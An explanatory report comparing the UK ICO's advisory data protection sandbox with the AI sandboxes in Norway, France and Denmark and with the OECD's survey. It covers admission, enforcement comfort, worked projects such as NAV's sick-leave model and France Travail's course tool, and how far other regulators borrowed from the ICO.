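# The UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox as a model for AI regulatory sandboxes abroad

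## How the ICO sandbox works and where it stops

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator works with selected organisations on an innovation for a limited time, with or without relief from the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, has run one since 2019 for organisations that want to use personal data in new ways. Participation is free, and participants have included start-ups, charities, banks, a police force and government departments. They receive advice on how to comply with the law but no exemption, meaning temporary legal permission to depart from a rule, and this shapes much of the scheme's design. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions. The regulator's role and powers stay the same, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Information Commission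 succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

### Origins in financial regulation

The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, opened the first scheme called a "regulatory sandbox" in 2016. A firm admitted to it could test a product on a limited number of real customers under the FCA's supervision. The FCA could give the firm a restricted licence for the test, explain how it interpreted a rule in the firm's case, or promise to take no enforcement action as long as the firm kept to agreed terms. In some cases it could also waive a rule, because the FCA writes much of its own rulebook and Parliament has given it the power to waive or modify those rules for a particular firm.

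A data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces a country's data protection law, generally cannot exempt companies from that law. The ICO publishes guidance on the UK GDPR (the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) and the Data Protection Act 2018, but both are legislation, and the ICO cannot release a company from them. They also give rights to the people whose data a company handles, who can go to court themselves whatever the regulator has told the company. Unless a legislature provides otherwise, as the EU has in part done for sandboxes under its AI Act, the authority can choose only what advice to give and when to use its enforcement powers.

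In its call for views in autumn 2018, the ICO told prospective participants that they "won't be exempt from complying with data protection law" (ICO, 2018). CIPL (2018), a think tank on information policy, replied that the lack of explicit provision for a sandbox in the legal framework would cause difficulties, but that the ICO could overcome them. The UK government's guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), now reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for schemes that modify or disapply legal requirements, and calls a scheme that offers guidance within existing rules an "advisory sandbox". The ICO's scheme is an advisory sandbox under these definitions.

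### From test phase to rolling admission

The ICO opened the sandbox to applications in March 2019. It received 65 applications and chose ten participants, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021), an account of the test phase. Heathrow Airport wanted to use facial recognition at check-in, bag drops and boarding gates. Onfido, an identity-verification company, was studying how to find and reduce bias in the machine learning models that match faces to documents. Other participants came from health care, housing, policing and universities. The ICO had planned for participants to stay no more than 12 months, but the COVID-19 pandemic began about halfway through, and nine of the ten finished between June 2020 and March 2021.

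The ICO then stopped admitting projects in fixed groups. It now admits a new project when an old one leaves and staff are free, and it narrows the field by announcing areas of focus. In November 2020 these were data sharing and the Children's code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. In August 2021 the ICO added innovative technologies such as privacy-enhancing techniques and distributed ledgers. After a call for expressions of interest in autumn 2023, it moved to emerging technologies, biometrics and what it calls exceptional innovations. The ICO's *Latest news* page records that the Department for Education joined that November. In March 2026 the ICO published its exit report on a Cancer Awareness Trust project, and that July it named legal services as a field in which it was working on new cases.

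### A project from application to exit

Yoti, a British company that makes identity and age-checking software, entered the sandbox after it reopened in November 2020. Its AI system estimates a person's age from an image of their face. Yoti wanted to extend the system to children aged six to 12 (seven to 12 in the ICO's 2021 review), so that providers of games and forums meant only for children could make those spaces safer.

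An applicant begins with an expression of interest that sets out its aims and timescale. The ICO added this stage after the test phase, when some applicants asked to be screened before preparing a full application. Staff sort the expressions of interest, discuss the scope of promising projects with applicants, and invite a formal application if both sides still think the work is worthwhile. In the test phase, an applicant had to show that its product used personal data innovatively, would bring a demonstrable public benefit, and fell in a "grey area" of data protection law. The ICO still looks for all three, and a project must now also fit one of its areas of focus.

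It was unclear how far the UK GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data applied to Yoti's software, which estimates a person's age from their face. The rules give biometric data extra protection as "special category" data, like health data, when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely, but age estimation software does not need to know whose face it is.

A successful applicant signs the ICO's terms and meets its assigned member of the sandbox team to draw up a sandbox plan. This agreed document sets the project's aims, tasks, safeguards and duration. In its guide for applicants, the ICO commits to finishing the plan within four weeks of that meeting. The standard terms also require an exit plan, so that the participant can close the project at any point with as little harm as possible to the people whose data it uses. The ICO may insist on further safeguards case by case, such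 as arrangements to compensate people for losses that a test causes.

Under the sandbox's terms, a product must be at a pre-launch stage, or its use of data must be about to grow significantly. Participants may process personal data in a live setting only for a pilot, internal development, testing or demonstration, and must tell the ICO beforehand. All the ordinary legal duties still apply, so a participant can run a pilot on real people only if it would also be lawful outside the sandbox.

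The ICO mostly gives participants informal advice, which it calls "steers". Staff hold workshops, review maps of where data travel, and comment on the participant's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a project's risks to people. The advice covers only UK data protection law, so a company planning to sell in the EU gets no official guidance on its position there. The advice does not bind the courts or the ICO, which may change its view later.

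Participants also receive what the ICO calls comfort from enforcement: a conditional assurance that an inadvertent breach during sandbox work will not immediately lead to regulatory action. The ICO promises to talk to the participant and establish the facts before it decides anything. It expects that action would be unlikely to be appropriate where the participant:

- looked for risks and took suitable steps to reduce them;
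- reported any actual or potential breach immediately;
- acted on the ICO's steers;
- stopped the processing in question;
- dealt with the ICO's concerns satisfactorily and in good time.

A participant is not formally required to follow the ICO's informal advice, but the ICO's assurance about enforcement depends partly on the participant doing so. The assurance covers only the product in the sandbox, and it does not stop another regulator from acting or a customer from suing. The company must still report any notifiable data breach to the ICO within 72 hours. Once the project has ended, the ICO undertakes only to take the company's participation into account, and it is more likely to act if the company withheld something important.

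At the end, the ICO may give a closing statement of regulatory comfort, a qualified view on whether the product appears to comply. FutureFlow, a start-up in the test phase that tracks flows of money to detect financial crime, obtained one. The ICO concluded that the platform appeared likely to process transaction data securely and without breaching UK law, but it limited this view to the information it had seen and the version it had examined. The ICO reported that the statement helped FutureFlow form partnerships. Even with a statement, companies may not market a product as "ICO-approved", and they need the ICO's written consent before telling anyone outside that they are in the sandbox.

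The ICO also publishes an exit report on what the project did and concluded, and the participant can comment on a draft. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the Cancer Awareness Trust follows the usual pattern of describing the product, setting out the data protection questions it raised, and ending with a closing statement. These reports let companies that were never in the sandbox learn from advice that is otherwise confidential. Yoti's project also affected other companies, because it led the ICO to amend its guidance on when biometric data count as special category data.

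### What participants misunderstood

Many of the difficulties the ICO met in the test phase were basic. Some participants believed that encrypting or hashing data made it anonymous and so put it outside data protection law (hashing turns a value such as a name into a fixed string of characters). The ICO explained that data remains personal if the organisation keeps the means to reverse the process, or if someone could identify people by combining the data with another source. Participants also had trouble telling controllers, who decide why and how to use data, from processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf. Some were unsure how to describe risks to people, rather than to the organisation, in an impact assessment. Others did not know how much data they could justify using when a research project became a working service.

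The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024) covers the next 14 participants, some of whom had similar problems. Zamna, which checks travel documents for airlines, stored coded signals without passengers' names. The ICO judged that these were still personal data because the airlines held information linking them to each passenger. Our Future Health, a large medical research programme, had planned to use its volunteers' consent as its legal basis, but changed this after the ICO pointed out that consent might be invalid if people could not withdraw their data from research already done. The gambling industry wanted operators to share the names and contact details of customers with serious gambling problems. Names and contact details are not sensitive by themselves, but the ICO found that being on the list revealed something about a person's health.

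The AI projects raised a similar issue. Good With was building a chatbot to give financial guidance to people aged 18 to 24, and users could type anything into it, including facts about their health that the company did not want. Good With planned to delete such material automatically. The ICO advised that collecting and deleting it would still count as processing personal data, so the company needed a legal ground for it and had to tell users what not to enter.

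Anonymisation and the division of responsibility caused trouble again three years later, which suggests that the early exit reports had not settled these questions for newcomers. However, the later projects were also more complex, and many involved several organisations sharing data.

### How much the sandbox achieved

Nearly all the figures on the scheme's results come from the ICO, which collected them from its own participants. In 2021 it reported that satisfaction had consistently been 90 per cent. For the 14 later participants, it reported average scores of 9.1 out of 10 for the application stage and 9.7 for the planning stage, where 13 replied. All eight participants who completed a survey after their projects ended agreed or strongly agreed that they better understood how to comply. Nearly all of them reported significant savings, for instance on legal advice. Two estimated savings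 of £100,000 to £499,999, and two estimated £20,000 to £49,999.

These numbers show that participants liked the service. They are weak evidence of anything more, because the groups were very small, the respondents were answering their own regulator, and the ICO did not compare them with similar companies outside the sandbox. Specific changes to projects are better evidence of the sandbox's effect. FlyingBinary, which was developing an online service for young people with conditions such as eating disorders, had planned to make data sharing with a clinician compulsory in acute cases. After discussions with the ICO, it switched off all sharing by default. Thames Valley Police cut the amount of personal data in a project on the causes of serious violence. The ICO also benefited, using its work with Onfido in its guidance on AI and its work with FlyingBinary in a framework on the best interests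 of the child.

The ICO has also claimed influence abroad. In 2021 it wrote, citing a law firm's blog post, that its sandbox had "helped to inspire" schemes in France and Norway. In 2024 it wrote that its staff regularly met data protection authorities and foreign public bodies that were considering sandboxes. These meetings make it plausible that other authorities borrowed from the ICO, but they do not establish which features, if any, those authorities adopted.

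### Where advice runs out

Advice helps a company that does not know whether its plan is lawful or how to make it so, but it is of little use when the law plainly forbids the plan, even if a short, closely supervised trial might show that the plan was safe. In January 2025 the ICO promised the Prime Minister that it would seek an "experimentation regime", under which businesses could depart from specific requirements for a limited time to test ideas (ICO, 2025). A year later it reported that the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that promotes changes in regulation, had given it money for feasibility and design work (ICO, 2026).

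The ICO published the resulting reports on 30 July 2026. According to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026), it found that a sandbox with time-limited exemptions from data protection law is feasible only with an Act of Parliament and safeguards for individual rights and the regulator's own independence. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) quotes the ICO as naming two limits of its existing scheme: the use of live personal information in cases that "push the boundaries of the data protection principles", and questions that require several regulators to balance risks between their fields. The ICO also warned that the public would have to trust such trials.

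Demand looks modest. The ICO estimated that about 36 organisations could use the new scheme through 2040 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). That is fewer than three a year, whereas the advisory sandbox took in 24 participants in roughly its first five years. The ICO still expected significant benefits, so the case for exemptions rests on the value of a few unusual projects. Parliament would have to weigh that value against the loss of protection for the people whose data those projects used.

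The decision belongs to the government, which plans to allow sandboxes across the economy. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill for this purpose in the King's Speech of May 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, a law firm's report, expected the Bill in Parliament within months. Under the plan the government described in July, ministers could temporarily modify or disapply legislation for approved businesses and, if a trial went well, propose making the change permanent. One use would be the AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators would jointly supervise AI products in live markets. The government took evidence on the Lab from October 2025 to January 2026, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Howard Kennedy's *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, another law firm's note, dates the Lab's announcement to June 2026,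 with the Ministry of Justice leading the work in the legal sector.

On 7 September 2026, the government was still promising powers to help businesses test new technologies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). The ICO has committed to making the existing sandbox faster and giving participants clearer conclusions, neither of which requires a change in the law.

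## Norway's sandbox for artificial intelligence

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened a sandbox in autumn 2020, about a year and a half after the ICO began taking applications. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, so Datatilsynet, like the ICO, offers advice but no exemptions. Unlike the ICO, Datatilsynet at first accepted only projects involving artificial intelligence (AI).

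### From national strategy to first round

The Norwegian government announced the sandbox in its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of January 2020. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang, lists the government's aims. The government hoped that organisations would understand the data protection rules better and bring AI products into use sooner, and that these products would serve as examples for others. It also wanted the authorities to notice risks early and to see which industries needed codes of conduct.

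The ministries that paid for the sandbox left its design largely to Datatilsynet, partly to protect the authority's independence and partly because they knew little about sandboxes. They granted NOK 3 million in 2020 and NOK 9 million (about $1.1 million) in 2021. The 2021 grant paid for expenses including salaries, administration and marketing, according to Emerging Tech Brew (2021).

By the first deadline, in January 2021, Datatilsynet had received 25 applications, 14 from private organisations and 11 from public ones. It chose four projects, which began in late March. Age Labs was looking for early signs of age-related disease in stored biological samples. Secure Practice wanted to profile employees by the security risk they posed, so that each could receive suitable training. The AVT project studied the use of AI to analyse pupils' activity in digital learning tools. NAV, the national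 labour and welfare administration, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave.

### What Datatilsynet took from the ICO

The ICO's sandbox inspired Norway's and provided much of its working method, according to Stenstadvold and colleagues. Datatilsynet commissioned their report, gave interviews for it and commented during the work, so it would probably have corrected a mistake on this point. Officials gave a similar account to Paul and Åm (2025) for *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, an academic study of the scheme. They said Datatilsynet had begun lobbying for sandboxes a few years before the strategy appeared, partly because of a trip to England and exchanges with the ICO. The ICO opened its sandbox only in 2019, so the earliest exchanges may have been about its plans rather than its experience.

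Contact continued after the launch. In March 2021 Datatilsynet released a podcast episode on how the British were succeeding with innovation and privacy. By 2023 Datatilsynet belonged to a European network of sandboxes that included the ICO and the French authority, CNIL.

It is less clear which features Datatilsynet borrowed, because neither the evaluators nor Paul and Åm list them. A law firm wrote in National Law Review's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021) that Norway was "following the ICO's framework", but this is weaker evidence than the statements of the officials involved. Some features may also have come from finance, where Norway's supervisor has its own sandbox. All these schemes have a time limit and a small group of selected participants, so these features do not show that Datatilsynet copied the ICO in particular.

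### How the two designs compare

| Feature | Datatilsynet | Compared with the ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI only until 2023, then digital innovation more widely | Different: any innovative use of personal data, later within areas of focus |
| Admission | Rounds with a deadline | Same as the ICO's test phase; the ICO now admits projects as places become free |
| Benefit to the public | Required | Same |
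| Unclear law | Preferred | Similar: the ICO looks for a legal "grey area" |
| Principles of responsible AI | Lawful, ethical and safe | Different: not among the ICO's entry criteria |
| Exemptions | None | Same |
| Enforcement | No intention of taking corrective measures during the project | Similar, but the ICO sets out conditions |
| Usual length | Three to six months | Different: up to 12 months planned in the ICO's test phase |
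| Lessons for others | Published plans and exit reports; openness a condition of entry | Similar, with more weight on openness |

To qualify in the early rounds, a project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the sandbox and fall under Datatilsynet's authority. Datatilsynet then favoured projects whose questions mattered to other organisations. An official described this to Paul and Åm as "helping many by helping one", and said that questions relevant only to the applicant should be handled through ordinary guidance. An internal committee interviews every applicant, and outside experts, including some from the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, help judge the benefit to society. Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice.

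The principles of responsible AI come from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, as the think tank DataEthics explains, so the sandbox did not take them from the ICO. They also cover more than the projects did. Some projects discussed discrimination, but Paul and Åm found that the discussions centred on data protection law and left out wider matters such as AI's carbon footprint.

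Dresner and Linkomies report in *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications* that participants must still comply with the law, but that Datatilsynet does not intend to take corrective measures against them while they take part. The ICO's comfort from enforcement is more detailed and comes with conditions. Datatilsynet has only stated its intent and keeps its full powers. Its officials told Paul and Åm that it would not share responsibility if a participant broke the law.

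Datatilsynet publishes both sandbox plans and exit reports, and it admits only applicants willing to be open about their work. Paul and Åm regard this as unusual. Foreign regulators often asked its officials why a business would accept such terms without an exemption in return. One official thought Norwegians' trust in the public sector made open discussion easier. Most projects were also at an early stage, and officials said nothing "horrific" had come to light in them.

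### Predicting sick leave at NAV

NAV entered the sandbox with an AI tool that was almost ready for use and its own detailed legal analysis. Judging by Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the project was more of a quality check than a joint development.

By the 26th week of a person's sick leave, NAV must hold a meeting with that person, the employer and whoever certified the absence, usually a doctor, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV's advisers have to decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting, so they must estimate whether the person will have recovered by week 26. NAV believed it was holding too many unnecessary meetings. It planned to train a machine learning model on the records of people previously on sick leave to predict how long a current absence would last. The adviser would see the prediction, with three factors pointing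 to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one, and would then decide whether to call the meeting.

NAV needed a legal basis both for developing the model with one group's data and for running it on another's. Under the GDPR, a public body may process personal data when necessary to exercise its official authority, but it also needs a basis in national law. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that basis has to be. NAV relied mainly on provisions of the National Insurance Act that require it to follow up people on sick leave and allow it to collect information for its tasks.

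Datatilsynet concluded that these provisions might be enough for using the model, since an adviser would be using a person's data to decide about that person's own meeting. Developing the model was harder to justify because NAV would need diagnoses, absence histories and free-text notes from a large number of people who were no longer on sick leave. Datatilsynet doubted that the provisions were specific enough to allow NAV to build an AI tool from these records. This doubt affected both stages, because NAV could lawfully use the model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. Paul and Åm write that NAV had no sufficient legal basis, but Datatilsynet expressed only doubt and left the final assessment to NAV.

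NAV also hoped to automate the decision fully eventually. The GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Datatilsynet thought that calling someone to a meeting could have such an effect, because a person who fails to attend may in the worst case lose sick pay. Not calling a meeting might not, provided the person had a real opportunity to ask for one. Datatilsynet also warned that the process could become automatic in practice, even with an adviser in charge, if busy staff accepted every prediction.

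To test the model for fairness, NAV compared its results across groups, such as men and women or people with different diagnoses. NAV treated failing to hold a needed meeting as a more serious error than holding an unnecessary one, because the law makes meetings the default. Even an accurate prediction could lead to a poor decision, since a pregnant employee, for instance, might be absent for a long time and still not need a meeting.

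These tests brought fairness into conflict with privacy, because NAV could not check how the model treated a group without knowing who belonged to it. The check raised fewer problems if the model already used that information. Otherwise, NAV would need new and possibly sensitive data. Using it would require a new legal assessment, and people would not expect NAV to use it for this purpose. Datatilsynet suggested that anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the project did not examine this in depth, and Datatilsynet accepted that there might be no complete solution.

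Datatilsynet concluded that NAV would need a clear basis in legislation to develop the model further. Datatilsynet's English summary, *NAV*, adds that other public bodies faced the same obstacle, because the laws that let them process personal data seldom allow for machine learning. Like the ICO's scheme, the project could identify the obstacle but not remove it.

When Paul and Åm interviewed three officials in autumn 2024, the recommendation appeared to have had no effect, which surprised the officials given NAV's size and influence. One of them said that when the law hindered innovation, the aim was to press the ministry for a change. Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles in this, because Datatilsynet is supposed to enforce the data protection law that was the obstacle.

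### The 2023 evaluation

Datatilsynet hired outside consultants to evaluate its sandbox, whereas the ICO mostly assessed its own. Stenstadvold and colleagues held 25 interviews or conversations: six with project participants, two with Datatilsynet's staff and managers, 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, and four with officials from the funding ministries, three of whom answered by email. They also studied project documents and had legal and technical experts review the exit reports.

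Applications fell from 25 in the first round to 21, then 11, then six in the round that closed in February 2023. Of the 63 applications, 19 concerned health care and 11 finance. Datatilsynet attributed the fall to less advertising and a narrower description of the projects it wanted. The evaluators found this plausible, but warned that so few applications might not yield the wide range of participants Datatilsynet sought.

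By April 2023 Datatilsynet had completed ten projects. The ministries had granted NOK 21.2 million by the end of 2022, or roughly NOK 2 million per completed project, though the money also paid for setting up and publicising the scheme. The evaluators did not examine whether the scheme was good value.

Participants were very positive about the sandbox. They valued having a partner who questioned their assumptions, and several gave Datatilsynet's legal views more weight than those of other advisers. One said that developing a product in a legal grey area would have been very risky without this help. The evaluators concluded that participants probably would not have gained as much in any other way. Their evidence for this is weak, because they had no comparison group and spoke to only one organisation that could have taken part but had not.

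Participants' main criticism was that legal questions crowded out technical ones. Some wanted more technical expertise from Datatilsynet, whose staff agreed that technology should have received more attention. First-round participants had also expected a finished method, but Datatilsynet was still working one out with them, so it had not taken a ready-made procedure from the ICO. Some of its lawyers were reluctant to give advice they were not completely sure of, and officials used to inspections found the advisory role difficult. The exit reports took too long to approve.

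The sandbox was also meant to help organisations that never took part, but the evaluators found it less successful at this. The newsletter had 591 recipients and most podcast episodes had between 600 and 900 listeners, but outside experts thought this material mainly reached people who already followed data protection. The exit reports varied in technical depth and seldom referred to guidance or decisions from other authorities. Datatilsynet had done little to measure who was using them.

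The evaluators recommended more technical expertise, faster approval of exit reports, permanent project managers, and more reports that combined lessons from several projects. They also recommended closer contact with universities and technology companies, and advised Datatilsynet to consider choosing priority areas, as the ICO does. The British scheme was therefore still a point of reference more than two years after Norway's sandbox launched.

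### Wider scope and a second sandbox

In 2023 the government made the sandbox permanent and widened its scope to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general, which brought it closer to the ICO's. But AI remained prominent. Datatilsynet chose four new projects that December, and generative AI, which produces text and other content, was an unplanned common theme, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. One participant, Juridisk ABC, was testing a tool for legal advice.

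Another, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can draw on all the emails and documents its user can open. NTNU gave it to 15 selected users and concentrated on three tasks, including writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. Paul and Åm write that if a student asked for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot would gain access to that health information. They add that it could also create sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting. Datatilsynet advised NTNU to map the data it held and to limit the tasks it used Copilot for, and NTNU decided against full deployment.

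More recent projects have involved a second regulator. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* includes four reports from February 2026, most of them from a joint sandbox with the Financial Supervisory Authority. In one project, described in Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts*, an alliance of almost 50 savings banks learned that the law gave them only limited scope to share data. Another concerned a channel for tips about insurance fraud, and Datatilsynet reports that the experience contributed to a Ministry of Finance consultation on changing the law. Such joint projects address one of the limits the ICO has named in its own scheme.

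Norway is also preparing a separate sandbox under the EU AI Act. In a June 2025 letter, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) placed it in AI Norway, a new unit of the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), rather than at Datatilsynet. Digdir is to run it with Datatilsynet and the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), which the government chose to coordinate supervision under the Act. Datatilsynet will take part in projects that use personal data and supervise their use of it.

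This sandbox comes from EU law, not the ICO's example, and it offers more than advice. In a presentation, Digdir listed relief from fines, help with certification, and the use of personal data to develop certain systems in fields such as public health. Officials at Datatilsynet told Paul and Åm that regulators might learn less from sandboxes that granted exemptions, and they expected the EU's version to be more secretive than their own.

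The three agencies also had to plan before they knew the detailed rules. The ministry asked for their final proposal by 14 November 2025 and told them to take account of the Commission's forthcoming implementing act, a binding measure on how AI sandboxes should operate. The Commission presented its draft that December and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026). The ministry had aimed to put a bill applying the AI Act before parliament in spring 2026. In June 2026, Kragh reported in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use* (2026) that Hans Christian Holte would lead AI Norway, which Digdir was responsible for establishing.

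## Other data protection authorities and the OECD's comparison

France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), invited its first sandbox applications in early 2021, a few months after Norway's Datatilsynet opened its scheme. Denmark followed in 2024. France and Denmark apply the GDPR, so their authorities offer advice but no exemptions, as do the ICO and Datatilsynet. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares the policies of its mostly wealthy member countries, has studied these schemes alongside others that suspend rules.

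### France's themed rounds

The CNIL does not regard its scheme as a regulatory sandbox. In its call for AI projects, *Sandbox* (CNIL, 2023), it explained that data protection law does not let it lift legal constraints, "even temporarily". It offers about six months of legal and technical advice instead. The call included nothing like the ICO's comfort from enforcement.

Each round has a single theme.

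| Round | Theme | Projects with the fullest support | Advice published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Health | Four, including a therapeutic game for minors with eating disorders | July 2023 |
| 2022 | Educational technology | Four, including a tool for exchanges between families and schools | July 2023 |
| 2023–24 | AI in public services | Four chosen; the published advice covers three | April 2025 |
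| 2025 | Services for older people | Three, including an AI system that detects worrying sounds and alerts carers | Still to come in May 2026 |

The CNIL advertised three places in the first round, according to *Call for projects* (CASD, 2021), a notice from a French data-access centre. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2021* reports more than 60 applications. The CNIL supported 12 projects, four of them intensively. *Digital health and EdTech* (CNIL, 2023) names those four and the four education projects that followed. In the latest round, described in the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it chose three projects and advised three more.

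For the AI round, the CNIL set out four selection criteria in its application form, *Bac à sable « IA au bénéfice des services publics »* (2023). A project had to serve the public interest and raise a new or important data protection question. It had to be advanced enough for the applicant to describe clearly how it would work, but early enough for the CNIL's advice to change it. The applicant also had to show a commitment to compliance and set aside enough staff. The first three criteria resemble the ICO's requirements of public benefit, a legal grey area and a pre-launch product. The CNIL put more weight than the ICO on the applicant's effort and expected the data protection officer and other relevant staff to take part.

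More than twenty organisations applied, mostly public bodies with plans for generative AI. The CNIL was to pass about ten applications to a committee of its own officials and outside experts, chaired by France's national coordinator for AI. The committee would interview the candidates and advise the CNIL's president, who made the final choice. In December 2023 the president chose four projects rather than the planned three, and the CNIL offered lighter support to four others, as it reported in *Artificial intelligence and public services "sandbox"* (2023). One of the chosen projects was Albert, an assistant for civil servants built on an open language model. The CNIL later published advice on only the other three.

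### What the CNIL advised on AI

The CNIL worked with the three organisations during the first half of 2024 and published its advice in April 2025 as *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »*.

France Travail, the national employment service, was building a tool to help its advisers choose among more than 20,000 training courses. A language model would suggest courses and local events based on a jobseeker's file and the adviser's prompts. The main question, as in Datatilsynet's project with NAV, was whether this was the kind of automated decision that the GDPR restricts.

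The CNIL first considered whether the tool's suggestions were decisions. It thought they could be, given the EU Court of Justice's broad reading of the word in a 2023 judgment. Whether the decisions were fully automated depended on the advisers, whose involvement might not count if they always passed on the tool's first suggestion. The CNIL therefore wanted advisers to understand how the tool worked and where it could go wrong, and to have the time and freedom to reject its suggestions. France Travail planned training and appointed staff to carry questions between its branches and head office. The CNIL saw no legal or similarly significant effect on jobseekers, because France Travail would always offer them some course and the tool did not control access to jobs. It concluded that the GDPR did not prohibit this use. Datatilsynet had been more cautious about NAV, where sick pay could be at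 stake.

To limit the data involved, the two teams went through the jobseeker's file item by item and identified details that the tool did not need and that might bias its suggestions. The prompts were harder to control, since advisers could type anything, including facts about a person's health or family. The ICO had met a similar problem with Good With's chatbot. The CNIL suggested several measures that France Travail could combine:

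- fixed templates for prompts, which would protect people well but make the tool less flexible;
- filters that block certain words;
- on-screen warnings when an adviser enters personal information;
- at the least, written guidance and training.

France Travail also wanted to keep the prompts so that it could test the tool for errors and bias. The CNIL advised that this was a separate purpose, which needed its own legal basis and a time limit on storage. Under the GDPR, checking for discrimination was not enough to justify using sensitive data, such as health information, so France Travail would have to test the tool with other data that might lead to discrimination. The CNIL noted that the EU AI Act might relax this restriction in defined cases. NAV had faced the same conflict between detecting bias and protecting privacy in its fairness tests.

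Nantes Métropole, the authority for the Nantes area, wanted to compare each household's water consumption with that of similar households and print recommendations on the bill. The CNIL considered Nantes's public task of supplying water the most suitable legal basis. Customers' contracts did not mention training an algorithm, so Nantes had to check that this new use was compatible with the original purpose. Nantes also needed information from other public bodies, some of it protected by tax secrecy. The CNIL helped to arrange talks with those bodies, which led to a promising legal route but not to access to the data, so Nantes carried on with fictitious data.

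This also limited the work on anonymisation. Like the ICO, the CNIL pointed out that coded data remain personal. To count as anonymous, a dataset must leave only a negligible chance that anyone could single out a person, link records about the same person or infer missing facts about them. Nantes tried two methods on its fictitious data and found that the data kept their statistical properties. Real data might be harder to anonymise because very high water consumption, for instance, might point to a single building.

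The Paris transport operator RATP wanted to detect events in its stations with "time-of-flight" sensors. These send out light and measure how long it takes to return, producing an image of shapes and distances in which faces are usually unrecognisable. When the CNIL chose the project, it described the technology as a way to ensure that RATP collected no personal data, but it later concluded in its advice that most of the uses it considered would involve personal data. Many of the sensors would cover areas that security cameras also filmed, and RATP could identify people by comparing the two sets of images. That possibility made the data personal, even if RATP never made the comparison. Where there were no cameras, the data would still be personal if the purpose was to send staff to deal with a particular person, such as an intruder.

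The CNIL still saw the sensors as a good way to collect less data than ordinary cameras do, which would help RATP show that its monitoring was proportionate. The CNIL also accepted that some uses were purely statistical, such as counting passengers to improve how stations are run. A system that immediately raised an alert or closed an entrance would not qualify as statistical.

France Travail therefore received a fairly clear answer, and RATP learned which of its uses the GDPR covered. Nantes, like NAV, still faced a legal obstacle. The publication records advice rather than results, so it does not show how well the finished products worked or whether other organisations learned from them.

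### Who credits the ICO

The evidence that the CNIL copied the ICO is weak. In its 2023 call for projects, the CNIL presented the sandbox as part of its own work to support innovation and did not mention the ICO. In its press pack *Bilan 2021 et enjeux 2022*, it linked the first round to a start-up strategy it had launched in 2017. The claim of British influence comes from the ICO, which cited a law firm's blog post, and from a February 2021 post by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. That post, quoted on PogoWasRight.org, described two European authorities as following the ICO's framework.

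The two designs overlap, and the ICO announced its first areas of focus in November 2020, shortly before the CNIL chose health as its first theme. But an authority with few staff and many applicants has an obvious reason to limit applications to a few areas, whether or not it has seen another do so. The two authorities later belonged to the same European network, but that does not explain choices the CNIL had already made in 2021.

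The Danish Data Protection Agency and the Agency for Digitalisation jointly run Denmark's sandbox for AI projects, which takes the GDPR as its starting point. Norway plans a similar division of labour for its AI Act sandbox. Like the French and Norwegian schemes, the Danish one offers dialogue with the regulator rather than exemptions. These similarities do not show that Denmark borrowed from the ICO.

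### The OECD's survey

The OECD's main study of the subject, *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes participants as firms that "obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes". This fits the financial schemes and Korea's sandbox, which grants businesses temporary waivers, but not the ICO, Datatilsynet or CNIL sandboxes. The OECD includes all three, while noting that participants must still obey data protection law. Elsewhere it uses a broader definition that covers extra guidance and regulatory comfort.

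The survey also covers Singapore, Germany, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta, Colombia, the proposed EU AI Act and an international network of financial regulators. Most entries are a paragraph or less. Colombia's is a single sentence about a sandbox for building privacy into products from the start, and it lists the mayor's office of Barranquilla as a participant. The survey shows how widely the idea had spread, but it does not compare the schemes' results.

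The OECD uses the ICO's scheme as its example of a sandbox that tests AI under one body of law. It describes Norway's sandbox as "inspired by the UK ICO regulatory sandbox", which agrees with what Norwegian officials have said, but does not say this about France's. The OECD also writes that Norway would exempt companies from any enforcement measures while they developed their products. This overstates Datatilsynet's position, which was only a statement of intent.

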